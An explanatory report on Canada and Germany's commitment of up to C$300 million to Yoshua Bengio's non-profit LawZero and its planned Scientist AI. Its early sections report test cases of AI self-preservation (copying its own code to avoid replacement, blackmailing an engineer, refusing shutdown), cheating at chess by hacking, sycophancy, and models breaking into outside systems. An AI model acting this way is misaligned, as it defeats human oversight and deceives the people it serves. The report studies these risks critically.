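# Canada and Germany's C$300 million for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety non-profit

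## What is LawZero, and why was it set up?

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero at the ALL IN conference in Montréal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit in June 2025. LawZero (2026) wrote in its release that day that the money is meant to pay for researchers and computing equipment to develop Scientist AI, a planned system that would predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own.

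The plan is a reaction to what the large AI companies are doing. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which need enormous amounts of compute (processing power) to train and run. Increasingly, they turn these models into agents. While a simple chatbot only answers a question, an agent takes many steps to reach a goal, such as booking a flight, or writing a program, running it and fixing it when it fails. At Davos in January 2025, Bengio said companies were pouring resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune interview, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*.

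LawZero is attempting the reverse with Scientist AI, which is supposed to be non-agentic, meaning that it would answer questions and make predictions but have no goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) contrasts a scientist, who wants to understand the world, with an agent, which sets out to change it to suit its own ends. LawZero calls its approach safe by design because the safety should come from how developers build and train the system, not from restrictions they add later. It hopes to use Scientist AI partly as a guardrail, a separate system that checks what somebody else's agent proposes to do and blocks it if harm looks too likely.

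### Bengio's turn to safety

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the pioneers of deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Practically all of today's prominent AI systems use it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and LawZero (2026) describes him in its board biographies as the most-cited living scientist in any field. His warnings about AI therefore concern his own life's work, and he says he put off making them for a long time.

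Bengio gives that account in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. For years, he wrote, he played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his research might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was far off and that other people would find the fixes in time. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he found that position too uncomfortable to hold. He told Goldman that he had felt "desperate" around that time, with no idea how anyone could solve the problem, and that wondering whether his children would have a future had finally overcome his resistance.

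Bengio went public with his concerns about AI in 2023. In May of that year, he told the Financial Times that the race between AI companies was becoming "a vicious circle" (Fortune, 2023), and he signed an open letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI" (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). His launch post, *Introducing LawZero*, traces the organisation to a new scientific direction he took that year, after seeing how fast private laboratories were moving towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could match or beat people across a wide range of tasks.

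People listen to Bengio's warnings because of his standing, but that doesn't prove him right. The two researchers who shared the Turing Award with him disagree about the risk. Hinton has also grown increasingly worried, whereas LeCun has said that today's AI systems pose no catastrophic risk to humanity.

By January 2026 Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, he told Goldman, and he was now very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. He credited a line of thinking he had developed at LawZero rather than any single breakthrough. He admitted that few of the researchers who worry about catastrophic risks share this confidence. He was also forecasting the success of his own programme while LawZero was looking for money.

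### The behaviour that prompted the launch

LawZero opened on 3 June 2025, and Bengio justified it by pointing to what frontier models had recently done in tests. *Introducing LawZero* lists deception, cheating, lying, hacking, self-preservation and, more broadly, goal misalignment, which means pursuing goals the developers did not intend. He gave three cases. In one experiment, a model learned that a newer version was about to replace it and secretly placed its own code where the new version would run. In another, described in the safety document that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models, the model could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In the third, a model that was losing at chess hacked the computer to win. *“Godfather” of AI calls out latest models for lying to users* (Criddle, 2025), based on his interview with the Financial Times, adds a fourth case,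 in which Palisade, a group that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model refused explicit instructions to shut down.

The blackmail took place in a fictitious scenario constructed by testers, and Bengio himself told Criddle that "right now, these are controlled experiments". Such tests show that a model can behave this way when the circumstances encourage it, but they give little idea of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Bengio worried that later versions might be strategic enough to deceive people in ways nobody would anticipate. By September 2026 LawZero had stronger evidence, and in its press release on the government funding it cited recent incidents of systems crossing safety boundaries.

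Bengio also went further than the observations when he wrote that they point to "an implicit drive for self-preservation". Imitation is half of his own explanation, so his case largely survives the objection that the models may only be copying the many characters in human writing who fight for their lives. Developers first train a model to mimic what people write, and then adjust it according to which responses people like best. "Both of these give rise to uncontrolled agency," he said in Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). On this view, the first step can pass on human drives, including the wish not to die, and the second rewards the model for pleasing people whether or not it is telling them the truth. *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* (Nolan, 2025) reported a mild example of the second effect from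 shortly before the launch, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had begun to flatter users excessively.

If the trouble starts in training, the filters and rules that a company adds to a finished model don't remove the source of the trouble, and somebody has to work out a different way of training. Bengio did not expect the leading companies to do this, which is the case for a new research organisation. He told Criddle that competition pushes the companies to make their models more intelligent without necessarily putting enough effort into safety. He told Goldman that he had spoken with people across the major laboratories and that many share his concerns, but that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He attributed this belief to "motivated cognition", a failing he later admitted in himself.

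### A non-profit with an outside board

The name LawZero alludes to the Zeroth Law of Robotics, a science-fiction rule that puts the protection of humanity above everything else (Zeff, 2025, *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*). LawZero (2025) said in its launch release that it had chosen to be a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", which could compromise safety.

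Bengio explained the market half of that argument in his Financial Times interview. A company that wants to grow very fast has to persuade people to invest a lot of money, and those people want a return. A non-profit has no shareholders to satisfy, so it lacks that incentive to cut corners. But OpenAI also began as a non-profit, and at the time of the interview it was trying to become a for-profit company because it said it needed more capital to compete. Bengio said he had no confidence that OpenAI would keep to its mission. The example weakens his argument as well as supporting it, because non-profit status did not protect OpenAI once its research became expensive enough, and LawZero's research also needs expensive compute.

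The part of the phrase about government has since become awkward for a different reason, now that the Canadian and German governments are set to become LawZero's largest backers.

LawZero's other safeguard is its board, whose six directors it announced on 15 January 2026. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, is the chair. The other directors are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who now heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Sir John Rose, who ran Rolls-Royce from 1996 to 2011; Valérie Pisano, chief executive of the AI institute Mila; and Bengio himself. A separate Global Advisory Council began with one member, the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, joined it in March 2026. Council members are unpaid, according to LawZero's announcement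 of her appointment.

LawZero made the two bodies jointly responsible for overseeing its strategy and keeping it to its mission of developing AI as a "global public good". For their first year, it also asked them to look after fundraising, the plan for obtaining compute, and expansion abroad. Bengio also wanted them because, he told Goldman, even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, and LawZero would have to decide whom to work with and how to share its results so that the technology did not become "a tool of domination". At the launch, he had similarly told Axios that no single person, company or government should control AGI.

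A former judge and two former prime ministers seem sensible choices for questions of that sort, but the board looks less well equipped to tell whether the technology works. Going by the biographies LawZero published, Bengio is the only AI researcher among the six directors, and the board oversees his research. LawZero describes the board as independent, and most of its members are, but Pisano runs the institute that LawZero grew out of and still works closely with.

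### People and money before the governments came in

Mila, the institute Bengio founded, is Québec's main centre for AI research. It incubated LawZero and then became its operating partner. BetaKit noted that many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila. Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director to concentrate on LawZero, but he remains an adviser to the institute.

LawZero started with a small staff. In its launch release, it said it had a technical team of more than 15 researchers, while Axios reported a total staff of about 15. Bengio said he planned to hire many more. To manage the growth, he brought in Sam Ramadori, who had run BrainBox AI, a company that uses AI to make buildings more energy-efficient. LawZero announced that Ramadori had become co-president and executive director, while Bengio continued to lead the science.

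Philanthropy paid for all of this at first. LawZero had raised about US$30 million by its launch. The donors were:

- the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants on risks from powerful technologies;
- Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving;
- Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt;
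- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who gave through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

Several of these funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good and whose supporters tend to focus on catastrophic risks from AI. Criddle reported the common criticism that the movement dwells on hypothetical disasters and neglects harms that AI already causes, such as bias and inaccuracy. LawZero lists algorithmic bias among the dangers it wants to reduce, but the incidents Bengio highlighted at the launch were all about deception and loss of control, which suggests that the critics are broadly right about his priorities.

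The Gates Foundation, which has no such reputation, added a grant in August 2025 for work on algorithms and on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. LawZero (2025) said the grant brought the total to more than US$35 million. It did not disclose the size of the grant, as Hemmadi (2025) noted in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, but the difference between the two totals suggests about US$5 million. The chip-maker NVIDIA came later. It is not on the donor list LawZero (2026) published in January 2026, but it is on the September list. NVIDIA makes its money selling processors to the companies racing to build AI, so it is an odd donor for an organisation that wants to be independent of commercial pressure, though one can't say whether this matters without knowing how much it gave.

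Bengio expected the first US$30 million to cover about 18 months of basic research. That is roughly US$1.7 million a month, and the money would have lasted until about December 2026. At the same rate, the next US$5 million would have covered another three months, or less as the staff grew. Axios warned at the launch that LawZero might struggle to raise larger sums. Bengio replied that he did not see funding as a roadblock, since more investors now understood the risks, and he mentioned governments as possible backers. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that LawZero was seeking money from the Canadian government in early 2026. LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total.

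## What exactly did Canada and Germany promise?

On 16 September 2026, LawZero announced "a commitment of up to $300M in joint funding from Canada and Germany", after being unable to say early that year how much public money it was seeking. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digitalization, presented the plan the same day at the ALL IN conference, where Bengio joined them. Solomon said there that no country could do this alone, according to Estado de Minas' *Canadá e Alemanha se aliam por uma IA "a serviço da população"* (2026), an AFP report.

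LawZero (2026) said it would hire researchers, open an office in Berlin, and work with the companies Hypertec and 5C to set up sovereign compute in Canada, meaning computing facilities on Canadian soil and under Canadian law.

LawZero published written statements from Solomon, Wildberger and Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, but none contains an amount, a date or a condition. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that Solomon, speaking in person, announced an investment of "up to $300 million" by the two countries. Canada's half would be about three times the C$50 million that Ottawa recently set aside for its own AI Safety Institute.

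Some of the coverage made the promise sound more definite than LawZero had. Fortin (2026) kept the "up to" in *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio*, but AFP left it out, and BetaKit wrote that LawZero "has secured" C$300 million. "Up to" makes C$300 million a maximum, so the governments could give LawZero much less and still keep their promise.

Governments often fund research by repaying an organisation's actual costs up to an agreed maximum, and "up to" is the normal way to describe such an arrangement. A minister would also say "up to" if officials were still negotiating the amount. The wording alone doesn't show which of these applies, or that the ministers were hesitating.

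### Adding up two currencies

LawZero did not say in its release how the two governments would split the funding. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gave C$150 million for Canada and €100 million (more than C$160 million) for Germany. Mondaq (2026), in a legal commentary on the conference, gave the same two amounts but described them as maximums.

These shares add up to slightly more than the advertised C$300 million. If €100 million was worth more than C$160 million that day, adding the C$150 million share brings the total to more than C$310 million, at least 3% above the advertised figure.

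Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary (a deputy minister) in Wildberger's ministry, gave a third version the next day. He told the Berlin broadcaster rbb that the two countries had put in €100 million each. The table converts all three at C$1.60 to the euro.

| Version | Canada | Germany | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | no split given | no split given | up to C$300 million |
| TVN24 | C$150 million (about €94 million) | €100 million (C$160 million) | C$310 million |
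| Jarzombek, on rbb | €100 million (C$160 million) | €100 million (C$160 million) | C$320 million |

Most likely, each government picked a round number in its own currency, and somebody then rounded the total for the headline. AFP's German report, which Unternehmen-Heute carried as *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, fits this explanation. It puts Germany's share at half of the C$300 million, "which corresponds to" €100 million. Half is C$150 million, which equals €100 million only at an exchange rate of C$1.50 to the euro, so AFP was rounding too.

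Jarzombek probably did the same in the other direction, turning Canada's C$150 million into €100 million when it was worth about €94 million. He was speaking loosely, since in the same sentence he called LawZero a company and said its AI would have "values and morals", an odd description of a system that LawZero wants to build without any goals. TVN24's split is better to use because it is more precise and Mondaq's matches it.

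C$300 million could also be a hard limit on the two shares together. Germany would then stop at roughly €94 million, and LawZero would lose about €6 million, which would hardly change what it can do.

On 17 September LawZero (2026) issued a German translation of its release that contained a bigger mistake. The headline gave the amount as up to 300 million *US* dollars, although the text underneath correctly gave it in Canadian dollars. The English headline had only "$300M", and the translator seems to have guessed the currency. A US dollar is worth considerably more than a Canadian one, so anyone who relied on the German headline would have overestimated the promise by far more than the few per cent at issue above.

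Germany's share is in euros, so its value in Canadian dollars will change by C$1 million for every Canadian cent the euro gains or loses. This matters less if LawZero spends the money in Berlin, where it will pay salaries and rent in euros. The German government apparently intends this. AFP quoted the digital ministry as saying that the German money would support "research and development work at the new German site".

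That is the most important condition disclosed so far. LawZero presented the C$300 million as one fund for one programme, but the ministry's statement suggests two funds in two places. The dedicated computing facility will be in Canada. If Germany requires its money to be spent on research in Berlin, Canada's C$150 million and whatever philanthropists give will have to pay for most of the Canadian hardware as well as the staff in Montréal. Depending on how strictly the ministry means "at", the terms might still let researchers in Berlin use German money to buy time on the Canadian machines.

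### From a letter to a payment

Public money usually reaches an organisation in stages, and people tend to talk about the early ones as if they were the last.

A letter of intent is an early step in which a government says it wants to support a project and is willing to work out the details, normally without a legal duty to pay. Canada had reached this stage with LawZero in February 2026, when The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported Ottawa's support without an amount. Germany had promised less. The two countries signed a joint declaration on AI that month, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) described LawZero's work only as "a potential area for future cooperation".

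An announced commitment adds a sum of money and political pressure to follow through. Two ministers have appeared on stage with Bengio, and both governments would look foolish if nothing followed. That makes some substantial payment likely, but LawZero could not sue either government over a press release.

A signed agreement creates legal obligations and fixes the conditions. Canada's federal government distinguishes between grants and contributions. An organisation that qualifies for a grant doesn't normally have to account for how it spends the money, but one that receives a contribution has to meet conditions in a written agreement, show what it spent the money on and accept audits. A contribution seems more likely for a sum as large as C$150 million. A German ministry usually awards project money through a formal funding notice, which sets out what the recipient may spend it on and what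 it has to report.

Even then, the government often pays the money in instalments over several years. Canadian funding agreements normally allow the government to reduce or withhold a payment if Parliament has not voted the money for that year. A German ministry can promise money from future budgets only as far as the Bundestag, the federal parliament, has authorised it to. Any German instalment due in 2027 therefore needs funding in that year's federal budget.

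On 16 September the C$300 million was an announced commitment. LawZero itself called it a commitment and mentioned neither a signed agreement nor a payment. Jarzombek said that the governments *had* invested the money, but he was talking about an announcement made the day before, so his wording is not good evidence of a transfer. Nor is LawZero's list of funders, which includes Canada and Germany but appears at the end of a release whose headline calls the money a commitment.

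EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026) reported on 4 November that Solomon's visit to Berlin early that month had produced no new funding terms or deadlines, though it would have been a natural occasion to go further. The cautious description is therefore still a commitment of up to C$300 million, and "secured" is too strong.

On LawZero's original budget, the donations it had disclosed would run out around March 2027. If the governments took most of 2027 to settle the terms, LawZero would have to ask its donors to cover the gap or put off the announced expansion. Canada's side should be fairly easy to follow, because federal departments have to publish quarterly lists of their grants and contributions above C$25,000. An agreement that Ottawa signed in the last three months of 2026 should appear by about the end of January 2027.

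### The missing terms

In its release, LawZero did not specify the funding's legal form, how many years it covers, any milestones, which budgets it will come from or who will own the results. Some of these details are administrative, but others could change the value of the promise.

How much the commitment would change LawZero depends mostly on how many years it covers. Over three years, C$300 million comes to C$100 million a year, which would transform an organisation that started with about 15 people. Over ten years, it comes to C$30 million a year, which would do little more than keep LawZero going at its original size, since its original budget was already about US$20 million a year. LawZero's talk of "world-class computing infrastructure" strongly suggests a period shorter than ten years, but the C$300 million total is consistent with either.

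The governments could release each instalment to cover inputs, such as salaries and processors, as long as LawZero documented its spending. That would suit basic research, where nobody knows in advance what will work, but payments would continue even if the idea proved wrong. The governments could instead pay only when LawZero reached agreed results. This would protect taxpayers better, but it might also push the researchers towards whatever they could demonstrate by the next deadline. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to escape this kind of government pressure, so the milestones will be a fair test of how much independence it has kept.

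It is also unclear whose budget Canada's share will come from. Solomon and Joly belong to the same department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, but each also oversees a separate regional development agency. Joly's agency covers Québec, where LawZero has its headquarters. The source of the money could affect the terms, since a regional agency would have more reason than the national department to insist on local jobs.

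Both Canadian ministers described the funding as "investing" in LawZero or its work, but a non-profit has no shares to sell to investors. Canada sometimes asks companies to repay contributions, though that would make little sense for a research organisation with no product. If the governments want something in return, most obviously rights over the results, they will have to write it into the agreements.

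The parties have described rather different aims. LawZero's stated mission is to develop AI as a global public good, which suggests that it should share its methods widely. Solomon wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms". Wildberger told the conference that the two countries wanted to turn research into trustworthy products, AFP reported. These aims could coexist if LawZero kept ownership, published its safety methods and helped companies in both countries use them. They would clash if either government demanded exclusive rights or first access, because a guardrail protects people only if the developers of dangerous agents can use it. The largest of those developers are in the United States.

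## Why did two governments decide to pay for it?

Canada and Germany started their AI partnership in December 2025 with business mainly in mind, and neither document Ottawa published about it at the time mentions LawZero. Nine months later, they committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. The partnership explains why these two countries funded it together, but not why they chose a non-profit with nothing to sell.

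### From a digital alliance to a funding commitment

Solomon and Wildberger met in Montréal on 8 December 2025, at a meeting of technology ministers from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. They agreed to form a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance covering AI, digital infrastructure, quantum technology and start-ups. As a first step, they would sign a joint declaration of intent on AI, a normally non-binding statement of what governments hope to do together. The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025) lists eight areas that the declaration might cover, with AI safety fifth, after computing infrastructure, policy exchange, research and commercialization, and adoption. The order may mean nothing, but the Government of Canada's press release about the same meeting, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration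 on advanced technologies* (2025), emphasizes commercial champions and productivity and doesn't mention safety.

The ministers signed the declaration on 14 February 2026 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders. The same day, they launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance to work with other trusted countries and depend less on foreign technology. According to the Canadian government's summary, cooperation under the declaration would focus on secure compute, research and commercialization, and talent. The government added that the ministers had discussed working with "leading research organizations advancing safe-by-design AI systems", including LawZero, and that the declaration identified this work as a possible area for cooperation. The declaration's own wording may differ.

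Solomon made LawZero sound more important than that. He said that the text he signed in Germany specifically mentions LawZero, and that the Germans were "very keen" because they saw Canada taking the lead on governance (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister seeks new investments through visits to Germany, Saudi Arabia, India*). If he was right, Germany was interested seven months before it announced any money. But he was describing another government's feelings, on a trip to find trade partners and investors for Canadian technology.

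He then travelled to Saudi Arabia and India. On 19 February, at an event alongside the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he disclosed that Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, The Logic reported. He also said that LawZero was starting a fundraising campaign to expand to more than 200 staff. In the speech, he gave safety as the reason for Canada's support, saying that safety research "cannot be an afterthought" and had to develop alongside the abilities of AI systems. He added that Canada needed its own infrastructure to support this research.

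Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy on 4 June that profiled LawZero and Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models. Canada had already said in February that Germany would be Country of the Year at the ALL IN conference in September, which effectively gave both ministers a deadline for finding something big to announce.

The LawZero commitment was one of several Canadian-German projects. According to Journal du Canada's *Le Canada accélère sur l'intelligence artificielle avec de nouveaux investissements* (2026), Solomon and Wildberger co-chaired the first meeting of the Sovereign Technology Alliance at the conference. Mila and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence also announced a partnership on subjects ranging from secure AI systems to Earth observation.

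### What the ministers hoped to gain

In LawZero's September release, the three ministers gave different reasons for the funding. Solomon said Canada's future in AI depended on systems that "reflect our values and protect our interests", and presented Scientist AI as homegrown innovation that would strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity. Joly talked about competitive industries, domestic capacity and good jobs. Both said that AI should be safe and responsible, but neither mentioned a danger that LawZero might protect people from.

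Wildberger called Scientist AI an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". He spent most of his statement explaining why it should be safe, saying that the approach was mathematically grounded and that the system would work purely from facts. He mentioned technological sovereignty only in his last sentence.

Ministers from both countries made both safety and economic arguments. Solomon had made the safety argument in New Delhi. Joly talked about jobs, but as industry minister she would probably have done so whatever the project was. Wildberger had talked in Munich about long-term economic strength and opportunities for companies, and his ministry also wants its money to support work in Berlin. When he met Solomon again in Berlin in November, he described the German approach as "sovereignty through partnership", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development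 Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026).

Sovereignty is the one reason all three gave in some form, and in practice it mostly means depending less on the United States. The German technology site heise online, in *Bridging the Atlantic*, interpreted the Munich declaration as a response to President Donald Trump's "America First" policy and an attempt to rely less on American and Chinese AI platforms. The Canadian broadcaster Global News, in *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S.*, connected the declaration to Ottawa's search for partners outside the United States. Solomon told Karadeglija that Canada had to open new markets because tariffs were making some existing ones harder to reach. Carney had recently given a speech calling on middle powers, countries with some influence that are not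 superpowers, to work together against economic coercion by the great powers. Solomon said people brought up the speech in every meeting he had in Munich.

The cooperation goes well beyond AI. In February, Joly signed a separate declaration with Katherina Reiche, Germany's economy minister, on industries such as cars, batteries and critical minerals, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains* (2026). The two governments were looking for joint projects in many fields, which gave them a reason to favour LawZero apart from its science.

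The underlying worry is that Washington could use American technology companies to pressure its allies. Scott (2026) wrote in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* that politicians in allied countries fear relying on companies that have been willing to put the White House's aims first. The Canadian government insisted in *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the country's AI infrastructure must not depend on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw.

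LawZero would only partly help with this. Its Canadian computing facility would be a real gain, but the government concedes in its strategy that nearly all AI processors are made abroad, so the facility would still need foreign chips. LawZero also has no finished model that a Canadian ministry or a German manufacturer could use in place of ChatGPT.

There is a better sovereignty argument for LawZero, though none of the three ministers made it in the release. If Scientist AI worked as a guardrail, Canada and Germany could use it to check what American agents were about to do in their hospitals, power grids and government offices. They could keep using foreign AI without relying on the developer's word that it was safe. The safety check would also give the two countries some control over technology they are unlikely to replace.

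The Canadian government also has an economic reason to care about safety. It wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12% in the year to mid-2025, and it argues in the strategy that people will use AI only if they trust it. Canada came 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems in a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. LawZero appealed to the same idea when it wrote that the world needs AI "trustworthy enough to be adopted".

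This argument is weaker than it looks. The strategy also cites Statistics Canada's finding that 78% of businesses not using AI don't see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. Making AI safer wouldn't give those businesses a use for it. People held back by distrust may worry at least as much about privacy or wrong answers as about agents that escape human control. LawZero could help with wrong answers if Scientist AI proved as reliable as planned, but the money would take years to affect how many Canadian companies use AI.

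### The alarm of summer 2026

The announcement followed several weeks of bad news about AI. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test. Researchers from large AI developers warned publicly that the technology could "kill all humans", perhaps within a decade, according to BetaKit. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, Carney called for a world institution, independent of AI developers, to oversee the technology, TVN24 reported. On the day of the LawZero announcement, European Commission president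 Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the leading AI companies to talks about slowing down.

LawZero cited recent safety incidents in its release but didn't name them. It probably meant the break-ins, which fit the description and had been in the news for weeks.

These events can't have started the process, because Canada had signed its letter of intent by 19 February, more than five months before Anthropic's first disclosure. The national strategy, which profiled LawZero, also came out before the summer. The summer's events may have mattered more for Germany, which had not promised any money in February. Wildberger's remark about uncontrollable agents would also have sounded more speculative six months earlier. But two governments rarely agree on a sum this size within a few weeks, and the ministers had known since February that they would meet at ALL IN, so officials must have done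 much of the work before the news broke. The incidents probably made the decision easier to defend and perhaps raised the amount.

Carney's proposal shows why a government worried about AI might fund research. A world oversight body would need the cooperation of the United States. Trump opposes slowing AI development, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both spoken in favour of it. But Canada and Germany can pay for a laboratory in Montréal and an office in Berlin without anyone's permission. In February, when Karadeglija asked Solomon whether Canada would take a leading role in AI governance, he pointed to Bengio's work. This was slightly evasive, since a research project can't force companies to do anything, though it can give regulators a tool they don't have now if it succeeds.

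### The comparison with Cohere

Readers can judge how much of the decision was about safety by comparing LawZero with Cohere, an AI company that the two governments support for openly industrial reasons. Cohere, founded in 2019, sells businesses and governments large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalized an investment of up to C$240 million, about a third of the total cost, in a C$725 million Cohere project to bring more computing capacity to Canada.

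At the same conference where the ministers announced the LawZero funding, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, presented an agreement to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. He called the result a "Canadian-German champion at the AI frontier" that would reduce the world's reliance on Silicon Valley, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). Officials from both countries signalled strong support, and Canadian government funding was under discussion. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Solomon and Wildberger talked in Berlin in November about building on both the LawZero investment and their support for the merged Cohere.

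The two projects look very similar on paper. Each has a Canadian headquarters, a German branch and plans for computing capacity in Canada, and ministers describe both in terms of sovereignty. The Canadian government also grouped them together in its strategy. It put LawZero in the chapter on "Scaling Canadian champions" rather than the one on protecting Canadians, which includes the money for the AI Safety Institute. In the champions chapter, the government wrote that Canada's safe-by-design research could lead the world in AI safety "if developed appropriately and scaled commercially", and that it would treat such capabilities as strategic assets. Further down, it praised LawZero for being a non-profit insulated from market pressures, so officials seem to want LawZero to succeed commercially while staying out of the market.

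The governments describe LawZero in terms that suggest industrial policy, but that alone doesn't easily explain why they chose it. Cohere has products and paying customers, and Canada plans a C$500 million fund that could buy shares in promising AI companies, so that taxpayers would share in any profits. LawZero has no shares or product, and its main idea might fail. A government that only wanted jobs, exports and a domestic alternative to American models would do better to put another C$150 million into Cohere or into data centres that any Canadian company could use.

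LawZero's research would also likely benefit companies well beyond Canada and Germany. If it found a reliable way to keep AI agents under control, companies in California would gain at least as much as companies in Ontario or Bavaria. That makes the research a poor industrial investment, but it is a normal reason for governments to pay for safety research, because no single company can capture enough of the benefit to fund it properly. So safety, or at least the wish to be seen supporting it, must be part of why the two governments funded LawZero.

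Bengio is famous enough that a government could back him for the prestige, without having thought hard about whether AI agents will escape human control. Prestige is difficult to separate from concern about AI safety as a motive, since he is now famous for his warnings as well as his research.

The governments don't seem to fully share Bengio's view of the danger. Canada and Germany also support Gomez, who at ALL IN criticised people in the industry for using talk of "extinction risk" to justify regulation that would hurt their competitors. Bengio warns of that risk too, though he has no AI company to protect. Gomez did want developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, so the two men are closer on policy than on the size of the threat. Canada's strategy mostly covers deepfakes, privacy, children and elections when it discusses the risks of AI, and it treats the most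 advanced systems as a matter of cyber and national security. It hardly mentions Bengio's main fear, that people will lose control of AI altogether.

Sovereignty and industrial policy therefore seem to explain most of the form of the commitment: which countries would pay, where the computers and the new office would go, and when the ministers would announce it. Safety and Bengio's reputation explain who would get the money. It is very hard to imagine either government making the same offer to an equally good laboratory in California, and almost as hard to imagine them offering C$300 million to a Montréal non-profit of this size that had nothing to do with AI safety.

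This mix of motives could make the funding last longer, because the ministers would still have reasons to continue if public alarm about AI faded. It also makes it easy for them to declare success, since a computing centre in Canada, an office in Berlin and a couple of hundred skilled jobs would satisfy much of what Solomon and Joly said they wanted, even if Scientist AI never made any agent safer.

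## What is LawZero trying to build, and how would it work?

Scientist AI is still a design, and LawZero is building and testing its parts one at a time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), published four months before LawZero opened, gives the fullest description. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for non-specialists, changed some parts of the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then set out the mathematics of the newest version.

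In *AI Scientists*, Bengio had already used the comparison with a scientist to argue that if a powerful machine had no goals, nobody would have to solve the problem of giving it the right ones.

### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues (2025) break agency down into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run programs. Goal-directedness is a tendency to favour one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them.

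A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it favours winning over losing. A spam filter that only estimates how likely each email is to be spam isn't goal-directed, but it becomes slightly so if its developers count every missed spam message as two mistakes. The definition doesn't involve feelings or consciousness.

On this account, people are at serious risk of losing control of a system only if it has all three ingredients, which are intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world). Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has no affordances. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and narrow the affordances. Scientist AI would answer each question with a probability, and only one probability would be correct, so it couldn't choose an answer for its effects. It would also keep no memory between questions, because an agent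 needs a lasting record of its goal to pursue it. Removing one ingredient should be enough in theory, but the designers restrict two because agency comes in degrees and they want a backup.

Most of the system's safety has to come from its lack of goals, because limiting how it can act on the world offers weaker protection. A doctor or minister may act on a probability it provides, and Bengio and colleagues concede that even a system that only answers questions can influence events through its users.

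That absence also applies only to the trained model, not necessarily to systems people build around it. Somebody could build an agent by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore expect to restrict access. The public could ask factual questions, but not questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug.

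### Weighing up explanations
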